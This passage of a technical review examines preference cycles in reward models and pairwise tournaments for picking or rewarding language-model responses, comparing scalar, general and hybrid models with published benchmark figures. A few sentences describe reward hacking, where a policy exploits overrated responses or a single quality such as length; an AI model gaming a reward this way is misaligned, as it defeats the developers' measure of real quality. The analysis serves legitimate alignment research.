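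For GPO, Zhang and colleagues prove that the average of the policies from all training rounds approaches the equilibrium. The latest policy may not, because training can keep moving it from A to C to B and back to A as each one becomes too common.

### Better scores on benchmarks without cycles

Zhang and colleagues trained scalar and general models on the same data, about 80,000 labelled pairs, and tested them on RewardBench. The last column shows the general model with the number of dimensions that scored highest on RewardBench, which slightly inflates its results.

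| Base model | Scalar | General, 2 dimensions | General, best size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 74.9% | 80.3% | 82.3% (6 dimensions) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90.6% | 91.4% | 91.9% (8 dimensions) |

Cycles in the test can't explain these gains, because RewardBench consists of separate pairs and a scalar model can get every one right. At most, cycles in the training labels could have made the scalar model less accurate. The training also seems to have differed, since the general model's loss multiplies its preference score by ten and the paper lists this setting only for that model.

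Huang and colleagues repeated the comparison on RewardBench 2 with the same base models and a later version of the training data. The general model's advantage almost disappeared. With Gemma-2B, the scalar model scored 55.9 percent and the general model 55.3 or 56.4 percent, depending on its size. With Llama-3.1-8B, the scalar model scored 70.1 percent and the general model 70.1 or 69.7 percent.

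To test cycles directly, Zhang and colleagues built them from UltraFeedback, a dataset that rates each response separately on honesty, helpfulness and other criteria. They switched criteria between pairs, so A might beat B on honesty while B beat C on helpfulness. The general model predicted 100 percent of these verdicts correctly, while the scalar model predicted 50.0 to 62.9 percent.

The scalar model scored about 62 percent on three of the four test sets, although the paper describes it as behaving like a random guess. No ranking can agree with more than two of the three verdicts in a cycle, so a scalar model can score at most 67 percent.

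The test shows that a general preference model can learn cycles if the labels contain them, but not how often real labels contain them. Fixed ratings on a single criterion can't cycle, so the cycles in the test exist only because the researchers switched criteria.

### Splitting preferences into a ranking and a cycle

Huang and colleagues argue that a general preference model has trouble representing a cycle and a clear winner at the same time. In two dimensions, a response can only beat responses whose vectors lie in the half circle on one side of it. A cycle of three responses with vectors 120 degrees apart doesn't fit in a half circle, so no fourth response can beat all three. Four dimensions allow such a winner in some cases, but for any fixed number of dimensions there is a cycle for which the model can't represent one.

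Their solution relies on a result from game theory, that any set of pairwise preferences splits into a transitive part and a cyclic part. For a small set of responses, the calculation is simple:

1. Give each response a score equal to its average log-odds against all the responses, counting zero against itself.
2. Subtract the score gaps from the log-odds. What remains is the cyclic part.

If the log-odds are 2 for A over B, 2 for B over C and 1 for A over C, the scores of A, B and C are 1, 0 and −1.

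| Pair | Log-odds | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B over C | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C over A | −1 | −2 | 1 |

The cyclic part favours A over B, B over C and C over A equally, although the judge's preferences are transitive.

The Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model (HRC) learns both parts together. It gives each response a scalar reward and a vector, then adds the difference in rewards to the antisymmetric product. A response with a high enough reward can beat every member of a cycle.

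On RewardBench 2, the smaller version of HRC, which has one reward and a two-dimensional vector, scored 57.6 percent with Gemma-2B and 71.0 percent with Llama-3.1-8B, 1.7 and 0.9 points above the scalar model. Again, cycles in the test can't explain the gains, because a scalar model could get everything right by scoring correct answers 1 and wrong answers 0.

HRC's lead over the four-dimensional general model probably comes from having a ranking built in. Extra capacity doesn't explain it, because the general model could reproduce HRC with the vector (r, 1, v₁, v₂) if its vectors didn't have to have length 1.

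HRC's lead over the scalar model is harder to explain, because HRC adds both capacity and the ability to represent cycles. This lead is also small compared with the effect of minor design changes. Removing one of three components, such as the limit on rewards, changed HRC's score by −1.1 to +0.6 points. For the larger version, three of these six changes improved the score.

The two parts aren't cleanly separated in practice. The cyclic part contains no ranking only if the vectors average to zero. With Gemma-2B, Huang and colleagues measured an average of about (0.13, −0.51), which has a length of 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1. They acknowledge that the cyclic part may contain some transitive signal.

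The results of policy training also don't suggest that cycles matter much. Huang and colleagues' own method, DSPPO, changes the weights of the two parts from round to round. With their settings, the weights are:

| Round | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 1.71 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 1.58 | 0.42 |

With Gemma-2B as the preference model, this schedule reached a length-controlled win rate of 44.75 percent on AlpacaEval, 1.75 points more than giving both parts full weight throughout. (Length control corrects for the judge's tendency to favour longer responses.) The schedule ignores cycles in the first round and gives them less emphasis afterwards, but it also increases the weight on the rewards, which may be what explains the gain. Training a policy on an ordinary scalar model with the same increase would help show whether it does.

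### General Preference Reinforcement Learning

The largest gains come from Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, GPRL, uses a general preference model with three planes as the source of rewards:

1. The policy writes eight responses to a prompt.
2. In each plane, the model measures how strongly each response beats the other seven on average.
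3. GPRL rescales these averages so that their spread is the same in every plane.
4. It adds them up, using weights that depend on the prompt, and raises the probability of responses with high totals.

A monitor also checks whether the differences between responses are concentrating in one plane, which could mean that the policy is exploiting a single quality such as length. If they are, the monitor lowers that plane's weight and keeps the policy closer to its starting point.

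The table compares GPRL with GPO and with GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that uses a scalar reward. All policies started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The preference models had 8 billion parameters, and GPT-4-Turbo was the AlpacaEval judge.

| Training method | Preference model | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPO | Scalar | 38.6% | 40.4% | 1,969 |
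| GPO | General | 41.5% | 39.0% | 3,249 |
| GRPO | Scalar | 40.5% | 41.9% | 1,893 |
| GPRL | General | 48.3% | 56.5% | 1,600 |

GPRL beats GRPO by 14.6 points after length control. But with GPO, training on the general preference model gave slightly worse results than training on the scalar one by the same measure, and much longer responses. Zhang and colleagues found that after three rounds, the general model led to a higher raw win rate but a lower length-controlled one, with both GPO and SPPO and with both sizes of preference model. How a method uses a general preference model therefore seems to matter more than whether it uses one.

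The comparison with GRPO changes the preference model, the rescaling and the monitor at once. Umer and colleagues attribute the benefit of using more than one plane to the multi-dimensional structure. A single plane can already represent cycles, so this benefit is separate from the ability to represent them. Several scalar rewards, each rescaled separately, might provide much of the same protection against exploiting one quality.

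The averaging in GPRL also cancels out a balanced cycle. If a group contains equal numbers of A, B and C, each response beats one rival and loses to the other by the same margin, so its average is zero. The cycle affects training only when the policy becomes unbalanced. If most of the group is A, C gets the highest reward, whereas a scalar model's ranking would stay the same.

### Why a scalar model needs fewer labels

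The extra freedom to represent cycles has a cost if there are none. Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, illustrate this with a simplified case. There are K responses to one prompt, and every pair gets n independent labels. Each response has a true reward, and the chance that response i beats response j is

$$P_{ij} = \tfrac{1}{2} + r_i - r_j.$$

An unrestricted preference model estimates each pair separately, from the n labels for that pair. A scalar model estimates a response's reward from all of its K − 1 comparisons, so each estimate pools many more labels. With probability at least 1 − δ, the largest error over all pairs is at most

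$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(K(K-1)/\delta)}{2n}} \quad \text{for separate estimates}$$

and

$$\sqrt{\frac{2(K-1)\ln(2K/\delta)}{nK^2}} \quad \text{for pooled estimates.}$$

The first bound is larger by a factor of order √K. With 100 labels per pair and δ = 0.05, the bounds in percentage points are:

| Responses | Separate estimates | Pooled estimates | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15.5 | 14.6 | 1.1 |
| 8 | 18.7 | 11.2 | 1.7 |
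| 32 | 22.2 | 6.6 | 3.4 |

Formenti and colleagues call the argument heuristic, and a larger upper bound doesn't prove a larger error. But the typical error is also larger here. When all the win rates are close to 50 percent, the standard error of a separate estimate is √(K/2) times that of a pooled one, or four times as large for K = 32 responses.

Larger errors can lead to reward hacking, in which a policy earns high rewards without giving better responses. Policy training searches for responses that the preference model rates highly, which can include overrated responses as well as good ones. Suppose 32 responses are equally good and each pair has ten labels. About one of the 496 pairs will have a unanimous winner by chance, and estimating each pair separately would turn that result into a certain preference.

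The danger is smaller if training averages over many opponents, as GPO and GPRL do, because this pools the labels again. The danger grows as the policy narrows to a few responses, because there are fewer different opponents to average over.

The √K factor also overstates the problem for Zhang and colleagues' model, which doesn't estimate every pair separately. Thirty-two responses form 496 pairs, but their unit vectors have only 32 free values in two dimensions and 160 in six.

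In their main experiments, Formenti and colleagues confirmed that general preference models make errors that a policy could exploit. They trained five such models and compared their average prediction with a language model's verdicts. The two disagreed on 24.3 percent of 37,614 new comparisons, and on 40.6 percent of the tenth of comparisons on which the five models differed most. The experiments included no scalar models, so these figures don't show whether general models are more vulnerable than scalar ones.

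Pooling labels across pairs helps only if a scalar reward fits the preferences. In a cycle where each answer beats the next 80 percent of the time, a scalar model is wrong by 30 points on every pair, however many labels it has. Estimating each pair separately brings the standard error below 30 points after three labels per pair. But if the cyclic part shifts a win rate by only 2 points, it takes 625 labels per pair to bring the standard error down to that size. With fewer labels, ignoring such a small cyclic part is usually more accurate than estimating it.

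### Choosing a model for a judge's labels

A scalar model is the better default for labels from a language-model judge. Most published cycle rates are below 5 percent, and many of those cycles are probably noise. A general preference model is also unlikely to distinguish a real cycle from a mistake if the data contain only two responses per prompt or one label per pair.

A general preference model is reasonable when repeated comparisons in both orders keep producing the same cycles and the developer wants to preserve them. The developer might want this if the model is meant to predict the judge's verdicts on many pairs with less compute. Stable cycles are a weaker reason to use such a model for training a policy, because they may come from a flaw in the judge. In a cycle of three responses, the equilibrium policy would then spread its answers over all three even if one is clearly better.

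The hybrid model suits labels that mostly follow a ranking but contain some stable cycles. Before using it, a developer can hold out some pairs from prompts with at least three responses and check whether the cyclic part improves predictions of the judge's verdicts on those pairs. If it doesn't, the scalar part is enough.

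## What do cycles do to tournaments that pick the best response?

When the strongest responses form a preference cycle, the draw of a knockout tournament can decide which of them wins. This matters only if they differ in quality. In that case, comparing every pair usually helps, though published accuracy gains over a knockout range from 0.1 to 5.7 percentage points.

### Formats and costs

*Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (Guan and Du, 2026) tests two other formats that lie between a knockout and a round-robin. In double elimination, a response drops out after its second loss. In a Swiss tournament, every response faces one with a similar record in each round, and the response with the best record after log₂ n rounds wins.

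| Format | Comparisons for 8 responses | Comparisons for 64 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Knockout | 7 | 63 |
| Swiss | 12 | 192 |
| Double elimination | 14 or 15 | 126 or 127 |
| Round-robin | 28 | 2,016 |

Guan and Du use five pairwise judges, each with its own criterion, such as logical soundness. Each judge sees the pair in both orders, so one comparison takes ten calls. With eight responses, a knockout takes 70 calls and a round-robin takes 280. However, the round-robin can make all its calls at once, while each knockout round has to wait for the previous one to finish.

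The extra comparisons in a Swiss tournament don't help find the best response when n is a power of two. With eight responses, four win in the first round, two of those win again in the second, and one wins all three. That response has the best record after the same matches it would play in a knockout, and the other five comparisons only rank responses that have already lost.

### How the draw can decide

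Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and all three beat D. Four responses can form three different knockout brackets:

| First round | Final | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B, C beats D | C beats A | C |
| C beats A, B beats D | B beats C | B |
| A beats D, B beats C | A beats B | A |

The winner is always the response that meets D first, because the other first-round match eliminates the only response that could beat it.

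Double elimination doesn't change this. In the first bracket, A beats B again on the way back to the final, where it loses to C a second time. That takes six comparisons, as many as a round-robin.

A round-robin gives A, B and C two wins each and D none, so the developer can see the three-way tie, which a knockout would not show. If the round-robin breaks the tie at random, each of the three has a one-third chance of winning, the same as in a knockout with a random draw.

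### What each format guarantees

Some guarantees hold despite cycles, provided that the judge always gives the same verdict on a pair.

A knockout always finds a Condorcet winner if there is one, since a response that beats every other response can't be eliminated.

If there is no Condorcet winner, the knockout's winner still beats every rival directly or through a chain of wins. This is because each eliminated response lost to one that either won the tournament or was eliminated in a later round. Following these losses leads to the winner in at most log₂ n steps for n responses, which is three steps for eight responses and six for 64. In the example, D cannot win because it beats no other response.

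But this guarantee is weak, because the winner of a knockout with 64 responses has to beat only six of them and could lose to the other 57 in direct comparisons.

Choosing the response with the most wins in a round-robin also finds any Condorcet winner. The chosen response, W, beats every other response either directly or in two steps, by beating a response that beats it. To see why, suppose W loses to X. If X also beat everything that W beats, X would have more wins than W, but W has the most. So W must beat some response that beats X.

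The response with the most wins also beats at least half of its rivals, because it can't have fewer wins than average. With 64 responses, it beats at least 32 others, while a knockout winner is only guaranteed to beat six.

Picking the response with the most wins isn't always safer than a knockout, though. In the earlier ranking of eight responses where the only wrong verdict is that the last response beats the first, the first and second have six wins each. Breaking the tie at random picks the first response half the time. A knockout picks it in six of seven draws, because the error matters only if the first and last responses meet in the opening round. Breaking the tie by the direct comparison between the two leaders would always pick the first response here.

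### When cycles do no harm

Developers often need only an acceptable response, not the best one. In *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026) prove that the response with the most wins is acceptable if at least one response is acceptable and the judge is right whenever it compares an acceptable response with an unacceptable one.

The proof only requires counting wins. Suppose there are b unacceptable responses. Every acceptable response beats all of them, so it has at least b wins. An unacceptable response can only beat other unacceptable responses, so it has at most b − 1 wins.

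The lemma doesn't require transitivity, so the verdicts can form any number of cycles among the acceptable responses and among the unacceptable ones. In the example with A, B, C and D, the cycle is harmless if A, B and C are all acceptable.

A knockout tournament gives the same guarantee with fewer comparisons. An acceptable response can lose only to another acceptable one, so at least one always remains.

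Real judges are far from meeting the lemma's condition. If half of a model's responses are acceptable and the selection may fail at most 10 percent of the time, Hanneke and colleagues' main bound requires six candidates and a judge that errs on no more than about 0.7 percent of pairs with one acceptable and one unacceptable response. These conditions are enough for the guarantee but may be stricter than necessary. In Guan and Du's tests, the combined vote of the five judges was wrong on 7.7 to 21.6 percent of such pairs, depending on the task and the model that wrote the responses.

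When the judge makes errors, cycles among the wrong responses can even help a tournament pick the best response. Suppose only one of eight responses is correct, and it has an independent 87.9 percent chance of beating each wrong one. The table shows how often each method picks the correct response.

| Method | Wrong responses form a ranking | Each wrong response beats exactly three of the other six |
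|---|---|---|
| Knockout | 68% | 68% |
| Most wins, ties broken at random | 56% | 97% |
| Most wins, two-way ties broken by direct comparison | 70% | 97% |

If the wrong responses form a ranking without cycles, the best of them beats the other six, so the correct response can lose its lead through a single error. If they form cycles and split their wins evenly, each beats only three others, and the correct response can lose two matches and still finish first. Cycles make no difference in a knockout, because the correct response has to win three matches either way.

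The effect is reversed among acceptable responses, where a ranking gives the best one more wins than a cycle would, and therefore a larger lead over the unacceptable ones.

Cycles do harm when they include both good and bad responses. If A is the only correct response in the earlier example, the verdict that C beats A is an error, and either method picks A only a third of the time.

### Repeated votes in *Reward Reasoning Model*

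*Reward Reasoning Model* (May 2025) has its judge, RRM, pick the best of eight responses to each question in MATH, a set of mathematics problems. It tests whether RRM picks better with majority votes, which can remove cycles that arise by chance. The round-robin uses Elo ratings, which, like Bradley-Terry scores, turn the gap between two responses' ratings into a chance that one beats the other.

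| Method | Judge calls per question | RRM-7B | RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knockout, one vote per pair | 7 | 88.2% | 90.0% |
| Round-robin with Elo, one vote per pair | 28 | 88.5% | 90.3% |
| Knockout, eight votes per pair | 56 | 88.7% | 90.4% |
| Round-robin with Elo, eight votes per pair | 224 | 88.8% | 90.5% |

At least one of the eight responses was correct for 91.7 percent of questions, so no method of picking among them could do better. The most common final answer, chosen without a judge, was correct for 86.8 percent.

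Elo outperforms the knockout in all four of the paper's comparisons, but by no more than 0.3 points. The lead shrinks to 0.1 points with eight votes per pair, which suggests that the round-robin mostly helped by averaging out random errors, though the differences are too small to be sure.

The paper doesn't count cycles, so its results don't show that they were rare. Many MATH questions probably had several correct responses, and a cycle among correct responses wouldn't lower accuracy.

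A harder test in the paper, with 32 responses per question, uses only knockouts. Taking five votes per pair instead of one raised average accuracy over three benchmarks from 66.8 to 68.2 percent for RRM-7B and from 77.4 to 79.7 percent for RRM-32B, but it also raised the number of calls per question from 31 to 155. A scalar reward model with 27 billion parameters, whose scores can't cycle, reached 55.8 percent on the same responses.

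### Aspect-wise tournaments

In Guan and Du's method, the five judges vote on each match. A judge can state no preference, and if the vote is tied, the winner is picked at random. The researchers tested three formats on two chess tasks. In the validity task, a model has to complete a move with a legal destination square. In the optimality task, it has to suggest a strong move, which a chess engine scores in units of one pawn. GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3.1-Pro each wrote eight responses per problem, and smaller models from the same families judged them.

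| Format | Validity, GPT-5.2 | Validity, Gemini-3.1-Pro | Optimality, GPT-5.2 | Optimality, Gemini-3.1-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knockout | 70.00% | 98.67% | 1.982 | 0.166 |
| Double elimination | 72.33% | 99.00% | 1.905 | 0.194 |
| Swiss | 70.33% | 98.00% | 1.940 | 0.173 |

No format is clearly best. With eight responses, a Swiss tournament should differ from a knockout only because of the pairings and random tie-breaks. Depending on the draw, the knockout scored between 68.7 and 71.3 percent on GPT-5.2's validity problems across five random brackets per problem, so double elimination's 2.3-point lead there may be mostly luck.

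Guan and Du take the narrow range as evidence that the bracket matters little. That is a fair conclusion about accuracy, but different brackets could still pick different responses to the same problem, for example when several correct responses form a cycle.

The quality of the comparisons mattered more than the tournament format. On GPT-5.2's validity problems, the knockout was 70.0 percent accurate when the comparisons covered different criteria. Accuracy fell to 61.7 percent when one judge was instead asked five times per match which response was better overall, with the majority answer deciding the match, and to 59.3 percent when it was asked only once. Repeating the question therefore helped less than asking about different criteria, probably because a judge tends to repeat its mistakes.

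### What the 28-pair diagnostic implies about cycles

For GPT-5.2's 300 validity problems, Guan and Du also compared all 28 pairs and picked the response with the most wins.

| | Problems with a correct choice | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Knockout | 210 | 70.00% |
| Most wins over all 28 pairs | 227 | 75.67% |
| At least one correct response available | 240 | 80.00% |

They conclude that the knockout captures most of the information in the full set of comparisons. A single response from GPT-5.2 was correct 57.3 percent of the time. The knockout added 12.7 points, and choosing the response with the most wins across all pairs added 18.3. By that measure, the knockout achieved about 70 percent of the gain from comparing every pair. But comparing every pair cut the number of missed problems from 30 to 13, a large improvement for a developer who can run four times as many comparisons.

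Guan and Du don't report how many problems had cycles or a Condorcet winner, but their results give a lower bound on how many had no Condorcet winner. If a response beats all seven others, both methods pick it, so they can disagree only when no response does. They must have disagreed on at least 17 problems, the difference between 227 and 210, so if both used the same verdicts, at least 5.7 percent of problems had no Condorcet winner. If Guan and Du ran new comparisons for the diagnostic, random variation may explain some of the difference.

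With the same verdicts, the cycles on these problems must have included both correct and wrong responses. The knockout's wrong choice and the correct response with the most wins each beat the other, directly or through a chain of wins, so they belong to a cycle, which may have more than three responses. Cycles among equally good responses can't explain any of the knockout's 30 misses, because a wrong response can win the knockout only if it or another wrong response beats a correct one.

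The paper does report that individual judges were transitive on 89 to 98 percent of triples, depending on the model and criterion. These figures can't be turned into a cycle rate for the tournament. The remaining triples may include tie violations, since each judge can state no preference. More importantly, a vote decides each match, and majority votes can form a cycle even when every judge is transitive, as in the earlier example with accuracy, clarity and brevity.

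### Ranking models over many prompts

Tournaments can also rank whole models. AlpacaEval normally compares each model only with GPT-4-Turbo's responses, so the ranking depends on that choice of baseline. When Xu and colleagues used each of their 20 models as the baseline in turn, only 20 percent of the models kept the same place in all 20 rankings.

A round-robin replaced the single baseline, and Bradley-Terry scores were fitted to the results. The table compares the resulting rankings with human votes on Chatbot Arena.

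| Method | Spearman correlation | Kendall correlation | Pairs of models in the wrong order, out of 190 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 81.4% | 63.2% | 35 |
| Round-robin | 85.4% | 68.4% | 30 |
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 95.0% | 82.1% | 17 |
| Round-robin, length-controlled | 96.4% | 86.3% | 13 |

If there are no ties, the last column can be calculated from the Kendall correlation. The paper's headline improvement, from 95.0 to 96.4 percent, therefore corresponds to four more pairs of models in the right order. Correcting for response length had a much larger effect.

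Resolving preference cycles can't explain the improvement, because the 20 models' average win rates contained no cycles. A round-robin also compares each model with 19 opponents instead of one, which adds data and reduces the influence of any single matchup. But with four calls per instruction for each pair, comparing all 190 pairs on 805 instructions takes 611,800 calls, ten times as many as comparing the models with a single baseline.

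To lower the cost, Xu and colleagues propose Swiss-Wise Iterative Matchmaking (SWIM), which adds one model at a time:

1. Compare the new model with a randomly chosen model from the ranking.
2. Update the Bradley-Terry scores.
3. Compare the new model with the closest-scoring model that it hasn't yet faced.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the number of comparisons reaches about log₂ of the number of ranked models.

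SWIM needs 65 pairs to rank 20 models, instead of the 190 in a full round-robin. Xu and colleagues found that it matched human rankings nearly as well as the full round-robin did. But SWIM chooses opponents unevenly, which can affect Bradley-Terry scores when there are cycles. It also favours closely matched opponents, where cycles are most common.

That risk is small when each result is an average over 805 instructions, because the standard error of a win rate is at most about 1.8 percentage points, even with one all-or-nothing verdict per instruction. But best-of-n selection often has only a few verdicts on similar responses by the same model. It also has to put the right response first, whereas a ranking of 20 models is still useful if a few adjacent models are in the wrong order.

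### Tournaments that supply rewards

Reinforcement learning can use the results of a tournament as rewards. In one experiment in *Reward Reasoning Model*, a policy wrote eight responses to each question. Each response was compared with four randomly chosen opponents, and the resulting Elo ratings were used as rewards. The policy's accuracy on two benchmarks improved steadily during training.

Giving each of the eight responses four random opponents takes 32 matches, four more than a full round-robin. If each response's opponents are chosen independently, about nine of the 28 pairs meet twice and about five never meet. This uneven sampling can turn a balanced cycle into a ranking, so comparing each pair once would be safer and take fewer matches.

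Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tournament-GRPO*, use knockouts instead to train a model to write long research reports. GRPO compares the rewards of several responses to the same prompt and raises the probability of those above the average. The method computes the rewards in four steps:

1. Shuffle the eight responses and split them into groups of two or four.
2. Have a judge pick the better half of each group. Each winner gets a point and advances to the next round.
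3. Repeat the whole tournament up to eight times with new draws, and add up the points.
4. Rescale the totals so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1.

After two epochs of training, the best version scored 55.09 on Deep Research Bench, a benchmark for such reports. Training with win rates from all 28 pairs resulted in 50.57, and the best baseline, which graded each response separately against a rubric, scored 50.71.

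These gains are less certain than they look. Yang, Chen and colleagues tried ten versions of the tournament, and the scores ranged from 46.04 to 55.09 without a clear pattern. They averaged 51.8, only 1.2 points above the result for win rates. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct was the judge both in training and on the benchmark, so the policy may partly have learned that judge's preferences. However, the paper reports that the method remains effective with another judge.

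Repeated tournaments also don't necessarily save comparisons. A knockout in pairs takes seven calls, so four repeats take 28, the same as a round-robin.

### What cycles could do to these rewards

The paper doesn't measure cycles, but the example with A, B, C and D shows how they could affect a tournament. The table compares the results of a single knockout, using the bracket that C wins, with the win rates from a round-robin. GRPO subtracts the average reward from each response's reward and divides by the standard deviation. If the result is positive, training makes that response more likely.

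| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knockout reward | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| GRPO's adjustment | +0.30 | −0.90 | +1.51 | −0.90 |
| Win rate in a round-robin | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |
| GRPO's adjustment | +0.58 | +0.58 | +0.58 | −1.73 |

In the knockout, training pushes B down as hard as D, even though B's place in the cycle is no worse than A's or C's. A different draw would do the same to A or C. Repeating the tournament slowly evens out the points, but with three repeats, the three brackets each come up once only 22 percent of the time. Since the draws are random, these errors add noise to training but don't consistently favour one response.

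A stable cycle could cause a more lasting problem, because each response's reward depends on what else the policy writes. Suppose six of the policy's eight responses are A, one is B and one is C. In a pairwise knockout, C wins unless it meets B in the first round, so it wins in six of seven draws. Training then makes C more common and could keep moving the policy around the cycle, as training with a general preference model can.

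The average reward wouldn't reveal this, because the points in every knockout in pairs add up to seven. Yang, Chen and colleagues also warn against judging progress by the reward curve, because each response competes against a changing set of rivals. A developer could instead compare the current policy with several saved earlier versions. If it beats the latest of these but loses to an older one, training may be going around a cycle.
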